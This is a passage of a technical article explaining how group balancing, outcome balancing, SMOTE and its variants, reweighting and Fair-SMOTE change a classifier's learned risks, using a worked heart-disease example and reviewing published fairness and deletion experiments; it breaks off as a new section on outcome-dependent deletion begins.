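Balancing a rare outcome changes the risk a model learns for every patient. Balancing demographic groups mostly leaves each group's risks unchanged, but changes how much weight each group gets when a model combines them. This limits what group balancing can fix. SMOTE adds further problems because its inventors designed it for the classes a model predicts, not for demographic groups.

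### Whose risk the model learns

Suppose a hospital trains a model to predict heart disease and leaves sex out of the data. For patients with features x, such as a certain age, blood pressure and cholesterol level, a flexible model with plenty of data learns

P*(Y|x) = Σ w_a(x) P(Y|x, a)

where the sum runs over the groups a. P(Y|x, a) is the risk of heart disease among members of group a with those features, and w_a(x) is the group's share of the training records with those features. Group balancing copies or deletes people whether or not they are sick, so it changes the weights w_a and leaves the risks alone.

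Suppose a dataset has 90 men and 10 women who share the same features apart from sex. If 27 of the men and one of the women have heart disease, the risk is 30 percent for men and 10 percent for women. A model without sex as an input predicts 28 percent for everyone. If the analyst duplicates the women's records until there are 90, the prediction falls to 20 percent. The overestimate for women shrinks from 18 points to 10, but the underestimate for men grows from 2 points to 10. Averaged over the 100 real patients, the error grows from 3.6 points to 10.

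A model that sees sex and is flexible enough to treat men and women separately predicts 30 percent for the men and 10 percent for the women, with or without balancing. The predictions are much the same if other columns reveal sex, because one of the weights is then close to 1. Balancing also has no effect where men and women with the same features have the same risk. In the remaining cases, it improves predictions for women and worsens them for men. Adding the sex column would improve predictions for both, though the law sometimes forbids using it in lending.

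The formula also shows that group balancing can't fix faulty labels or poor measurement. Suppose men and women with the same features both have a true risk of 20 percent, but doctors miss half of the women's cases, so the women's recorded risk is 10 percent. With 90 men for every 10 women, the sex-blind model predicts 19 percent, which is nearly right for everybody. After group balancing it predicts 15 percent, because the faulty labels get more weight. Similarly, if a test distinguishes sick from healthy people less accurately among women, duplicating the women's records doesn't improve the test.

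### 9,000 men and 1,000 women

Suppose the hospital's data contain 9,000 men, 20 percent of whom have heart disease, and 1,000 women, 5 percent of whom do. That is 1,800 sick men and 50 sick women, and an overall prevalence of 18.5 percent. If the analyst copies women's records until there are 9,000, the data contain 450 records of sick women. Overall prevalence falls to 2,250 in 18,000, or 12.5 percent, while the rates for men and women stay the same.

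This pushes predictions in the opposite direction from outcome balancing. A model that does not use sex as an input and is well calibrated on the balanced data predicts an average risk of 12.5 percent there. If the features are only weakly related to sex and disease, it will predict about 1,250 cases among the original 10,000 patients, 1,850 of whom are sick.

Undersampling reaches the same 12.5 percent by deleting 8,000 men. The number of positive cases drops from 1,850 to 250, and a model that sees sex gets nothing in return, because the women's records are exactly the ones it had before. The 95 percent margin of error on the men's base rate, meanwhile, widens from 0.8 points to 2.5. (When the aim is the best accuracy for the worst-off group, some theory is kinder to undersampling.)

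Under every method, there are still only 50 real women with heart disease. A sample of 1,000 real women gives their base rate to within about plus or minus 1.4 percentage points. A program that treats the 9,000 balanced records as 9,000 different women would report a margin of 0.45 points, so oversampling can make a small group look well studied.

Group balancing is most useful when the model is too simple to treat the groups separately. A logistic regression with one coefficient for blood pressure must use the same slope for both sexes. With nine men for every woman, that slope is close to the men's, and balancing moves it towards the women's. A separate slope for each sex would avoid this compromise, but the women's slope would then be estimated from 50 cases.

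Equal numbers need not be the best mix, even for a simple model. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) derives a linear classifier's accuracy in each of four cells from the proportions of those cells in the training data. The proportions affect accuracy only through two numbers that determine the classifier. Because the four proportions sum to 1, three of them can vary freely, so many different mixes produce the same classifier, and a fully balanced mix need not be the only good one.

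### When a group's share matters

In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) proved a bound on how much a group's share of the training data can affect accuracy in that group. The bound applies to two models that share the same internal representation of the data and differ only in the mix of groups used to train the final layer. Let ε be the largest difference between the groups, among people with the same outcome, in how often the representation falls in any given region. The two models' accuracy for a group can then differ by at most 2ε plus the difference in their overall accuracy. If men and women with heart disease have similar representations, and so do healthy men and women, changing the ratio of men to women can't change accuracy for either sex much more than it changes overall accuracy.

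The bound is loose. In a test with images of red and green digits, where colour had nothing to do with the task, ε was roughly 0.085, about the same as for random groupings. At that value the bound allows accuracy to change by up to 17 points, but accuracy barely changed.

The experiments are better evidence than the bound. Alloula and colleagues fixed the number of training records and raised one group's share from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten, using chest X-rays, skin images and online comments as well as the digits. A model was equally accurate on older patients' X-rays whether or not it had trained on older patients. A model trained without skin images from one source was almost 10 percent less accurate on images from that source. The separation between groups in the model's representation reliably predicted how much extra data would help, but a group's rarity in the original training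 data and the model's initial accuracy on it did not. Attributes such as the camera or X-ray view separated the images more than sex, age or ethnicity did. With two large radiology models, balancing by view or procedure added two to three points of accuracy, and balancing by gender or race had little effect.

In these experiments, a larger share of women meant more real examples of women, which oversampling cannot supply. The gains are therefore roughly an upper limit on what resampling could achieve for the same groups, and for demographic groups they were usually small. However, the experiments used images and text, and fairly coarse groups such as white and non-white. Groups may separate differently in a table with few columns.

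### What happens to the outcome column

When an analyst runs SMOTE with sex as the class, the algorithm treats heart disease as another feature. It generates a diagnosis for each synthetic record using its rule for that type of column, whereas duplicating a woman's record copies her diagnosis.

To match the men, SMOTE must create 8,000 women. Real women have a base rate of 5 percent, so about 400 of the new ones should be sick. Suppose at first that the diagnoses of neighbouring women are independent of each other. There are three likely rules:

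- SMOTE-NC takes a vote among the seed's five neighbours. At least three of the five must be sick, which has a probability of 0.00116, so about 9 of the 8,000 are sick.
- Plain SMOTE interpolates between the seed's 0 or 1 and the partner's. If the analyst rounds the result to the nearest whole number, a sick woman paired with a healthy one gives a sick record half the time, and about 400 are sick.
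- If the software instead cuts off the fraction, 0.97 becomes 0. Only pairs in which both women are sick give a sick record, with probability 0.05² = 0.0025, so about 20 are sick.

With the vote, 59 of the 9,000 women in the balanced data are sick, or 0.7 percent instead of 5. The odds ratio for heart disease between men and women rises from 4.75 to about 38. Researchers have also measured this kind of distortion on real data. A model with sex as an input would learn that women hardly ever get heart disease.

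Which rule applies depends on how the analyst has stored the column. According to *Over-sampling*, the user guide for the imbalanced-learn toolbox, SMOTE-NC gives categorical columns only values that already occur in the data. In the source code from around version 0.11, *Base class and original SMOTE methods for over-sampling*, by Lemaitre, Nogueira and colleagues, excludes the seed from SMOTE-NC's vote, so a sick seed does not count towards a sick record. For plain SMOTE, the same code interpolates every column and then converts the result to the data type of the input. Lemaitre's *Utilities for input validation* does this conversion for each column of a pandas table, the usual format for data in Python.

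Converting a decimal to an integer in Python's data libraries drops the fraction. If a pandas table stores a diagnosis as the integers 0 and 1, SMOTE's interpolated values are therefore truncated without warning. If the table stores it as decimals, values such as 0.37 remain, and the analyst has to notice and round them. SMOTE-NC can also truncate a diagnosis, because its automatic setting treats a column as categorical only if pandas has marked it so, and an ordinary 0/1 column counts as a number.

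Sick women tend to be older and to have similar test results, so they cluster, and real diagnoses are not independent between neighbours. The table gives the expected number of sick women among the 8,000 for three arrangements of the 50 real ones, assuming that every woman's neighbours come from her own cluster.

| Where the 50 sick women are | Vote of five | Interpolated and rounded | Interpolated and truncated |
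|---|---|---|---|
| Spread at random among all 1,000 | 9 | 400 | 20 |
| 30 among 100 high-risk women, 20 among the rest | 131 | 400 | 76 |
| 40 among 50 high-risk women, 10 among the rest | 377 | 400 | 257 |

The vote produces too few cases of the disease where fewer than half of the neighbours have it, and too many where more than half do. Truncation always loses cases. SMOTE-NC also includes the outcome column when it computes distances, so women with the same diagnosis lie closer together than their other measurements imply. Real data will usually fall somewhere below the table's first row, though for a disease with a 5 percent base rate, few neighbourhoods are likely to resemble the last row.

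An analyst can avoid all this by running SMOTE separately on sick and healthy women, creating 400 sick records and 7,600 healthy ones. Every new record then has a known diagnosis. The 400 new sick records all come from 50 real women, eight for each.

### Balancing the cells instead

Once the analyst samples within cells, the women's base rate no longer has to stay at 5 percent, and several methods change it on purpose. *Representation Bias in Data* (Shahbazi, Lin and colleagues, 2021) summarizes the oldest, which come from Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders. In the hospital data, their sampling approach would add sick women and healthy men, and delete healthy women and sick men, until sex and disease are unrelated. Uniform sampling chooses records at random within each cell, while preferential sampling duplicates or deletes borderline cases first. Kamiran and Calders also proposed weighting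 the records instead, and "massaging", which changes the labels of the people a simple classifier ranks as most likely to belong to the opposite class.

The standard weight for a cell is P(Y)P(A)/P(Y, A), which is the share the cell would have if outcome and group were independent divided by its actual share. For sick women the weight is 0.185 × 0.1/0.005 = 3.7, so the 50 of them count as 185. Massaging would reach the same base rates by relabelling 135 healthy women as sick and 135 sick men as healthy.

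*Bias in Machine Learning Software* (Chakraborty, Majumder and Menzies, 2021) introduced Fair-SMOTE, which goes further and makes every cell as large as the largest. It builds each artificial record from a random member of the cell and two of its nearest neighbours in that cell. For a categorical column it picks one of the three records' values at random, which preserves rare categories better than SMOTE-NC's vote. The table compares these schemes on the hospital data, along with ratio matching, where the analyst adds only sick women until the women's base rate equals the men's.

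| Scheme | Men, sick | Men, well | Women, sick | Women, well | Base rate, men | Base rate, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 1,800 | 7,200 | 50 | 950 | 20% | 5% |
| Group balancing by adding | 1,800 | 7,200 | 450 | 8,550 | 20% | 5% |
| Group balancing by deleting | 200 | 800 | 50 | 950 | 20% | 5% |
| Kamiran and Calders's weights | 1,665 | 7,335 | 185 | 815 | 18.5% | 18.5% |
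| Ratio matching by adding | 1,800 | 7,200 | 238 | 950 | 20% | 20% |
| Fair-SMOTE (cell balancing) | 7,200 | 7,200 | 7,200 | 7,200 | 50% | 50% |

The methods in the last three rows impose base rates on the data. Fair-SMOTE does this most drastically, creating 143 artificial sick women for each real one. If a flexible model has sex as an input, the odds formula for outcome balancing applies to each sex separately, so women's predicted odds of disease rise by a factor of 950/50 = 19 and men's by a factor of 4. A woman and a man who each have a true risk of 10 percent get predictions of 68 and 31 percent, so at a threshold of 0.5 the model flags only the woman. Cell balancing is therefore equivalent to training on the original data and flagging women whose risk is above 5 percent and men whose risk is above 20 percent. That may be a defensible policy, but an analyst could adopt it openly by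 choosing two thresholds.

Chakraborty and colleagues compared Fair-SMOTE with ordinary outcome balancing on data sets such as Adult, where the outcome is a high income. Men make up 86 percent of the high earners and 60 percent of the low earners. Running SMOTE on income makes high earners half of the data but leaves them 86 percent male. Based on the published shares, the share of high earners rises from about 31 to 59 percent among men and from 10 to 26 percent among women, which widens the gap from 21 to 33 percentage points. With logistic regression, the gap in true positive rates between men and women grew from 0.24 to 0.37. With a random forest it stayed at about 0.16, which is consistent with SMOTE's weaker effect on forests' predictions.

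With logistic regression, Fair-SMOTE cut the difference to 0.02, raised recall from 0.42 to 0.71, and lowered accuracy from 0.83 to 0.73. It also had higher recall and F1 than two earlier methods for reducing bias, with similar fairness scores. But Fair-SMOTE balances the outcome, which raises recall at a fixed threshold, and the earlier methods don't aim to do this. Tuning the threshold for all three methods would have made the comparison more even.

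In Fair-SMOTE's second step, the analyst trains a logistic regression, switches each person's sex or race, and deletes the people whose prediction changes, between 3 and 19 percent of the records depending on the data set. Chakraborty and colleagues treat these people's labels as biased. But the test only finds people close enough to the decision threshold for the model's use of sex or race to change their prediction, and their labels can be correct.

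### When equal base rates help

Whether it makes sense to equalize the base rates depends on why sex and disease are related. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, studied this with causal graphs, diagrams of which variables influence which. Balancing works if the outcome shapes the features, the group affects only separate features, and the link between group and outcome is an accident of how the data came about. They built an example from images of digits by adding a strip of noise whose colour strongly predicted the correct answer. When the colour stopped being informative, a model trained on those images got 38 percent right in its worst group. Balancing the data raised this to 84 percent.

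Some changes to this set-up made balancing fail or reduce accuracy. With a second misleading feature, worst-group accuracy reached only 56 percent. When the noise colour depended on both the digit and the group, worst-group accuracy was zero. Many medical measurements similarly depend on both the patient's condition and their group. For example, the normal level of troponin, a marker of heart damage, differs between men and women.

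In the third case, the features cause the outcome, as smoking causes heart disease. Schrouff and colleagues proved that balancing can then create new links between the group and the features. If 40 percent of sick women smoke, compared with 20 percent of healthy ones, raising the women's rate of heart disease in the data from 5 to 18.5 percent raises their share of smokers from 21 to 23.7 percent, and the women in the balanced data no longer resemble real ones. On product reviews, a task of this type, balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 9 to 40 percent. However, overall accuracy was 57 percent, compared with 66 percent for a model trained on data with only the outcome balanced.

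A hospital seldom knows the full graph, and a data set can mix all of these cases. On photographs of celebrities, where women are far more often blond than men, balancing raised a model's worst-group accuracy from 31 to 67 percent when the test data were also balanced. That was still well below its overall accuracy of 84 percent.

### Groups are not regions

SMOTE assumes that the space between two neighbouring members of the small class probably belongs to that class. Chawla and colleagues wanted the artificial records to widen the region that a classifier assigns to calcifications. When the small class is women and the classifier predicts heart disease, it assigns no region to women, so there is no reason to widen the area of "female" measurements.

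Women also don't form a compact cluster. A hospital's female patients include 28-year-olds in maternity and 80-year-olds with broken hips. Interpolation does little harm where records are dense, because a woman's nearest neighbours are probably similar to her. But where records are sparse, SMOTE interpolates between unlike people, and an artificial 54-year-old between a new mother and a frail pensioner resembles neither. Records quickly become sparse within cells such as sick women. The factor (K/n)^(1/d), which governs how far artificial records fall from their seeds, is 0.07 for 1,000 women with two columns, 0.32 for the 50 sick women with two columns, and 0.89 for the same 50 with twenty columns.

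The variants that focus on class boundaries have a further problem, because the analyst's choice of label determines which boundary they use. Borderline-SMOTE picks its seeds by how many of their neighbours are in the other class, which in the code by Lemaitre and colleagues means any record whose label differs from the class being enlarged. If the label is sex and women are the class being enlarged, the seeds are women whose measurements resemble men's, regardless of how close they are to the boundary between sick and well.

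If men and women had identical feature distributions, each of a woman's ten nearest neighbours would be a man with probability 0.9, because of the class ratio. About 35 percent of the women would have ten male neighbours, and Borderline-SMOTE would classify them as noise. It would classify nearly all of the other 65 percent as "borderline". Where the features differ, Borderline-SMOTE concentrates the new records on atypical women, and ADASYN gives the most new records to the women with the most male neighbours. If those women have more or less heart disease than other women, either method also changes the women's base rate of heart disease, which plain group balancing would leave unchanged.

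### The case for oversampling a group

On the other side, Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Clifton (2023), in *On Improving Fairness of AI Models with Synthetic Minority Oversampling Techniques*, set out to prove that SMOTE-style oversampling reduces unfairness while keeping errors within bounds. They divide people into a privileged and an unprivileged group, and outcomes into favourable and unfavourable, such as high or low income. They then add artificial members to the unprivileged group, all with the favourable outcome, until the two groups' base rates match, which is ratio matching.

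Their first theorem states that adding unprivileged records with the favourable outcome lowers the Schilling statistic, the average share of a record's nearest neighbours that belong to its own group. The statistic is 1 when two groups are completely separate and 0.5 when two groups of equal size are thoroughly mixed. The proof assumes that records with the favourable outcome are mostly surrounded by privileged records, so new unprivileged records placed there will have privileged neighbours.

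That assumption is plausible where groups overlap, but SMOTE can violate it by making several artificial women from the same seed, who then become each other's neighbours. The statistic also depends on the sizes of the groups. For thoroughly mixed groups with 90 and 10 percent of the records, it is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. It falls as the sizes become more equal, so a lower value does not by itself mean that the groups have become more alike.

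The second theorem limits how differently a model can treat the groups. The difference in their rates of favourable predictions is at most

½ d̂ + 2√((d log(2m) + log(2/δ))/m)

Here d̂ measures how well any model of the chosen type can tell samples from the two groups apart, d measures that type's flexibility, m is the number of records sampled from each group, and the bound holds with probability 1 − δ. The difference in error rates has the same bound plus λ, the combined error of the best single model for both groups. If oversampling makes the groups harder to tell apart, d̂ and the bound both shrink.

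The second term is large at realistic sizes. For a logistic regression with 14 columns (d = 15), 1,000 records per group and δ = 0.05, it is 0.69, so the theorem's upper limit on the gap between men and women is at least 69 points. A more basic problem is that the shrinking bound compares men with the enlarged group, which includes artificial women, while real women remain as different from men as before. A bound for real women must also include the distance between them and the enlarged group, and each artificial record that brings the enlarged group closer to men tends to move it further from real women.

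The experiments are more persuasive. Zhou and colleagues generated the records with ADASYN and compared their method with six others on five data sets (Adult, COMPAS, German Credit, medical expenses and bank marketing), using four kinds of model and averaging ten runs. On Adult, their method had the least bias overall without a loss of accuracy. Kamiran and Calders's weights came next, followed by "reject option" classification, which changes the predictions for people near the decision threshold in favour of the unprivileged group.

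They also assumed the original Adult labels were right and deliberately relabelled up to half of the high-earning women in the training data as low earners. The table shows some results for logistic regression. The last two columns give the difference between women and men in true positive rates, and the average of the differences in true and false positive rates.

| Share of high-earning women relabelled | Method | Balanced accuracy | True positive rate difference | Average difference |
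|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 0.747 | −0.392 | −0.337 |
| 10% | Oversampling | 0.729 | −0.012 | −0.009 |
| 50% | None | 0.737 | −0.672 | −0.535 |
| 50% | Oversampling | 0.724 | −0.029 | −0.026 |
| 50% | Reject option | 0.714 | 0.032 | 0.039 |

Oversampling almost removed the differences and lowered balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, by less than two points. Deleting up to half of the high-earning women, instead of relabelling them, gave similar results. Group balancing could not have reduced the differences nearly as much, because copying women at random would have kept the proportion of false labels the same.

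The method also had clear failures. On the medical expenses data, a support vector machine trained with the artificial records gave almost everyone the unfavourable prediction, and reject option worked best overall. In the bank data, where the privileged group was 97.2 percent of the customers, no method helped the support vector machine or the neural network without a serious loss of accuracy. Results also depended on which combination of group and outcome the researchers enlarged. An earlier version of the work, *Improving Fairness of AI Systems with Lossless De-biasing* (Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Clifton, 2021), used plain SMOTE on COMPAS, a set of criminal records where the favourable outcome is not reoffending. The rate of that outcome was 61 percent for white defendants and 51 percent for others. Adding artificial records of non-white defendants who did not reoffend, until both rates were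 61 percent, worked better than adding records of white defendants who reoffended, until both rates were 51 percent. The 2023 experiments on COMPAS used the second approach, with ADASYN, and the reported results were good.

The experiments also do not isolate the effect of interpolation. The closest competitors were a set of weights and a rule for changing predictions, neither of which creates records. On Adult in the 2021 version, the average difference in error rates fell from 0.2 to 0.01 with SMOTE and to 0.025 with weights. Much of the benefit evidently comes from changing the base rates. Duplicating high-earning women would change them too, but the researchers did not test this.

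### Why the women's base rate is lower

The mixture formula and the case for oversampling do not contradict each other, because they rest on different assumptions about the recorded risks. The formula takes P(Y|x, a) as given, and group balancing leaves it unchanged. Zhou and colleagues regard the recorded risks as the product of unfair treatment and assume that fairly treated groups would be well mixed, so their method deliberately changes P(Y|x, a).

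The belief that groups should have equal base rates may be right when the outcome is itself a human decision, such as hiring. It often isn't right for death or a tumour, and a model trained on equal base rates will then overestimate one group's risk or underestimate the other's. Balanced accuracy and differences in error rates would not reveal this, because neither measures calibration.

Even where the labels are biased, equal base rates are a guess at the size of the bias. If doctors missed half of the women's heart disease in the hospital data, the true base rate for women would be 10 percent. The recorded rate would be 5 points too low, and matching the men's 20 percent would make it 10 points too high. In the experiments with relabelled women, the researchers chose the women at random, so the mislabelled women resembled those with correct labels, and interpolating between correctly labelled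 cases put new records in roughly the right places. Real data seldom have this advantage, because doctors are more likely to miss women whose symptoms are unusual, and SMOTE has no recorded cases among those women to interpolate from. Finding them takes new information, such as a better test given to a random sample of the women recorded as healthy.

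## Experiments that remove members of a group and try to recover the original result

When a hospital's data is missing women, an analyst can't tell whether SMOTE has repaired it, because nobody knows what the complete data would look like. Researchers therefore create the gap themselves. They take a data set that they treat as complete, set some records aside for testing, and fit a model to the rest to get a reference result. Then they delete part of one group from the training records, apply SMOTE, undersampling or another method to what remains, and fit the same kind of model again. They also fit it to the untreated reduced data to measure how much harm the deletion did.

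Deletion experiments can expose failures that ordinary benchmarks miss. A method that raises women's base rate from 5 percent to 20 percent may do well on a fairness measure, but the researchers know that the original rate was 5 percent, so they can see that the method has changed the data instead of restoring them.

These experiments compare a method's result only with the result from the original data. If doctors had already missed half of the heart disease cases in women, a perfect method would restore a data set that still lacked those cases.

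Deleting records by rule is also simpler than real exclusion. A program drops women at random or according to a column in the table, while real patients are missing because they have no insurance or live too far away, reasons that may be related to their illness and absent from the table. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (2026) studies both situations. It simulates selection in All of Us, a US research programme with national data, using a formula based on variables such as income or insurance. It also compares All of Us with MIMIC-IV, the records of a single hospital, where the reasons for selection are complex and unknown.

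Researchers may also simulate the fault that a method was built to fix. *FairSelect* (2026) tests fairness methods on artificial clinical data sets that each isolate one source of bias. For example, it tests reweighting on data in which group and outcome are linked, and standardization on data with shifted measurements. Such tests can show that a method works on its intended problem, but a hospital rarely knows which problem its data has, and there may be several.

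### Which deletions do harm

In the earlier hospital example, 50 of the 1,000 women have heart disease. If a researcher deletes women at random, the base rate among the remaining women stays at about 5 percent. Deleting mostly older women lowers the base rate, but the risk at any given age stays the same, so a model that includes age can still learn it. But deleting half of the sick women leaves 25 cases among 975 women, or 2.6 percent, and no model can learn the true risk from those records alone.

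Unless the deletion depends on the outcome, a suitable model gives the right answer on average without any treatment. Its estimates are noisier because the data include fewer women, and neither SMOTE nor undersampling can recover the lost information.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) confirms part of this on artificial data. Deleting members of one group at random had no effect on overall performance or any fairness measure, except in degenerate cases, but deleting them according to a relevant feature produced representation bias.

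Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, ran a similar experiment on five tabular data sets and two sets of medical images. They deleted 20, 80 or 100 percent of the disadvantaged group from the training data, left the test data unchanged, and averaged the results over ten runs. In separate runs they kept everyone but relabelled some of the group's positive cases as negative. The tabular models did not take group membership as an input. The table gives the gap in true positive rates between the advantaged and disadvantaged groups for some of the data sets, using logistic regression for the tabular data and a neural network for the X-rays.

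| Data set and disadvantaged group | Nobody deleted | 80% deleted | Everyone deleted | 20% of positives relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, women | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Adult, unmarried people | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| COMPAS, Black defendants | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| US census employment, non-white people | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Chest X-rays, women | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

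Deleting 80 percent of the group barely changed the gap, and even deleting all of it widened the gap significantly in only two of the eight comparisons. Relabelling a fifth of the positive cases often did at least as much harm as deleting the whole group. With all the positive cases relabelled, the gap for women reached 0.55 in the Adult data and 0.48 in the X-rays.

Ceccon and colleagues did not test SMOTE, but their results limit what it could achieve. Deleting 80 percent of the women in the Adult data moved the gap from 0.08 to 0.09, so a resampling method could recover only 0.01. Any larger improvement must come from something other than undoing the deletion, such as a changed base rate.

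With 20 percent of the positives relabelled, six of the eight comparisons showed a smaller gap when the group was left out of training than when it was included, though most of those differences were within the noise. Oversampling a group with faulty labels could therefore widen the gap. Ceccon and colleagues warn against treating their findings as a reason to neglect inclusion. They suggest using scarce, good data on disadvantaged groups to test models, where it is more useful than in training.

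Where selection does hurt a model, correcting it can be hard. *Feature-Weighted Maximum Representative Subsampling* (2026) deliberately made training samples unrepresentative and compared six treatments, some of which select a more representative subset of the records. On data from a bank's marketing campaign, the part of the error that persisted across 50 training samples was 0.116 with each of the six treatments, compared with 0.097 with representative training data.

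### SMOTE and undersampling with a known odds ratio

Juwara, El-Hussuna and El Emam (2024), in *An evaluation of synthetic data augmentation for mitigating covariate bias*, tested SMOTE, undersampling, random oversampling, two other corrections and their own generator, synthetic minority augmentation (SMA). They used logistic regression throughout, on simulated data and four health data sets. They measured both predictive performance and the odds ratio for the group variable, which is the odds of the outcome in one group divided by the odds in the other when the remaining columns are equal. Epidemiologists are often more interested in this ratio than in the predictions.

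In the simulation, each of 500 artificial data sets had 5,000 records, split evenly between two groups, and the true odds ratio was 1.25. The researchers kept 70 percent of the records for training, then deleted between 15 and 95 percent of one group's training records. In one version, they deleted records at random. In the other two, they deleted only records with a particular value in another column, which was almost unrelated to group in one version and more closely related in the other.

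These removal rules are mild compared with real exclusion. Even the "strongly" associated column differed little between the groups, equaling 1 for 40 percent of one group and 35 percent of the other. None of the rules depended on the outcome.

They ran the same experiment on the 2014 Canadian Community Health Survey, deleting women and using cardiovascular health as the outcome. The table shows the results of random deletion in both settings.

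| Treatment | Simulation, 50% deleted | Simulation, 80% deleted | ROC AUC, simulation, 50% | Survey, 50% deleted | Survey, 80% deleted | ROC AUC, survey, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.72 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 0.70 |
| No treatment | 1.49 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.61 | 1.66 | 0.69 |
| Undersampling | 1.38 | 1.17 | 0.70 | 1.59 | 1.60 | 0.70 |
| Random oversampling | 1.45 | 1.02 | 0.71 | 1.59 | 1.65 | 0.70 |
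| SMOTE | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 1.85 | 1.82 | 0.68 |
| Propensity-score matching | 1.44 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 1.44 | 1.50 | 0.70 |
| SMA | 1.24 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 1.59 | 1.56 | 0.70 |

With half of the group missing, SMOTE reversed the association, making the group with higher odds appear to have slightly lower odds. The main results cover three deletion rules, each at 15, 50 and 80 percent, and in all nine combinations SMOTE's estimate was further from 1.25 than the estimate with no treatment. At 15 percent random deletion, SMOTE's estimates also had a standard deviation of 1.18 across the runs, about eight times that of the other methods.

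Despite its reputation for wasting data, undersampling came closer to the true result than no treatment in seven of the nine combinations. At 80 percent random deletion, it came closest of all the methods.

The untreated estimates are puzzling, though. In theory, when a regression has the same form as the model that generated the data, deleting records at random should make its estimates noisier without shifting their average. With a standard deviation of 0.19, the average of 500 independent runs should be accurate to about 0.01, so chance can't explain an average of 1.49. Juwara and colleagues attribute the shift to the missing records, but something else in the set-up probably contributed. This makes it hard to judge how much any method "recovered". However, SMOTE still did worse than leaving the data alone.

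The deletion percentages are also hard to interpret under one rule, which removed only members with a zero in a particular column. About 40 percent of the group had a zero there, so the rule can't have removed 80 percent of the whole group. If the figure means 80 percent of the eligible members, only about a third of the group was removed, which may be why the untreated odds ratio stayed between 1.30 and 1.32 at all three deletion levels.

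### The Canadian survey

The survey data give a cleaner comparison because the untreated odds ratio changed little, from 1.58 to at most 1.66. With 15 percent of the women deleted, SMOTE gave close estimates of 1.52 to 1.57. With 50 or 80 percent deleted, it gave 1.79 to 1.89 under all three rules, while undersampling stayed between 1.59 and 1.61. The article's text also gives the original odds ratio as 1.55, which would put these higher SMOTE estimates even further off.

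Juwara and colleagues also measured how much each method's 95 percent confidence interval overlapped with the original one, where 1 means identical intervals and 0 means no overlap. SMOTE scored 0 in five of the six settings with 50 or 80 percent deleted. Its score of 0.66 in the sixth looks like an error, because SMOTE had the same estimate (1.85) and standard error (0.02) under a different rule and scored 0 there.

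SMOTE also made the estimates look more precise than they were. The survey has 63,522 respondents, and deleting 80 percent of the women left about 4,000 of the original 20,000 in the training data. SMOTE's standard error was still 0.02 or 0.03, about the same as for the full data, because the regression treated the artificial women as real respondents. With undersampling, the standard error was as high as 0.05. An epidemiologist using SMOTE would have reported an overly large sex difference with high confidence.

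ROC AUC alone would have revealed little of the problem. In the survey, it was 0.68 or 0.69 after SMOTE at the higher levels of deletion, compared with 0.70 for the original data. Moving the odds ratio from 1.58 to 1.85 shifts the score of every member of one group by 0.16 on the log-odds scale, which reorders people whose scores were already close but leaves most of the ranking intact.

The survey experiment suggests that SMOTE can give a worse answer than the incomplete data when the aim is to learn how a disease differs between groups. Yet Rodriguez, a program director at the US National Cancer Institute's Center for Cancer Health Equity, describes SMOTE as a help with imbalanced biomedical data in a post on the institute's website about making up for the shortage of data on understudied groups.

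It is less clear why SMOTE went wrong. The article does not state how SMOTE handled the outcome column, whether by majority vote, interpolation or some other method, and it leaves the details of the methods to a supplementary appendix. A vote that erased cases of disease among artificial women could explain the survey result if the odds ratio compares men with women. It would not easily explain why the odds ratio fell in the simulation, where it compares the intact group with the depleted one. For that ratio to fall, the outcome had to become more common in the depleted group, or SMOTE had to distort the other columns that the regression adjusts for. Two of those columns also contained only zeros and ones, so the handling of categories matters for them.

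### How the tree-based generator compared

SMA builds a synthetic version of the whole reduced data set, keeps only the synthetic members of the depleted group, and adds enough of them to restore the group's original share. It generates the columns one at a time, using boosted trees to predict each column from the ones before it. For a categorical column, SMA draws a value at random according to the predicted probabilities, so about 5 percent of the synthetic records with a predicted risk of 5 percent will be cases. Because the trees are trained on all groups, the synthetic records can also reflect patterns from the larger group.

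SMA had the best results up to 50 percent deletion. In the simulation, its odds ratio under random deletion was 1.25 at 15 percent and 1.24 at 50 percent. In the survey, its confidence intervals overlapped with the original by about 0.9 at 50 percent deletion, compared with a little over 0.8 for undersampling. The survey odds ratios were nearly the same, at 1.59 for SMA and 1.59 to 1.61 for undersampling.

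Juwara and colleagues say that no single method was consistently best at 80 percent removal. In the simulation, undersampling came closest to the original result under random deletion, random oversampling came closest under the rule with the nearly unrelated column, and SMA came closest under the remaining rule, at 1.24. SMA did least well on the smallest data set, 277 breast cancer patients, which gave the trees little to learn from.

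Some features of the comparison favoured SMA. Its estimates are averages over 100 synthetic data sets, while the tables show no such averaging for the other methods. Averaging over repeated undersampling would reduce noise too. In summarising fairness across the four data sets, the researchers counted a method as an improvement if it moved a gap closer to either its original value or zero. In the survey, the original gap in true positive rates was 0.092, so a method could count as an improvement by erasing a difference present in the complete data.

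The senior author also had a commercial interest in the subject. CHEO Research Institute's *Aetion acquires synthetic data trailblazer Replica Analytics* describes El Emam as the co-founder and chief executive of Replica Analytics, a synthetic-data company, who went on to run it for its new owner. ISPOR's *Khaled El Emam*, a speaker profile, lists him as senior vice-president of Replica Analytics, and the article lists the company among its affiliations. The code is public, but according to ehealthinformation.ca's *Bias mitigation*, some of it relies on proprietary software, for which the comments suggest open-source alternatives. These facts don't make the SMOTE results wrong, and undersampling, in which the company had no stake, also beat SMOTE, but they are a reason to want an independent test of SMA's narrower lead over undersampling.

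### Deleting only the positive cases

None of these three rules depended on the outcome. Diana and Tolbert (2024), in *Correcting Underrepresentation and Intersectional Bias for Classification*, studied the more harmful case, where positive records go missing at a different rate in each group and all negative records remain. Their example is college admissions, where a university never observes the success of applicants it rejected.

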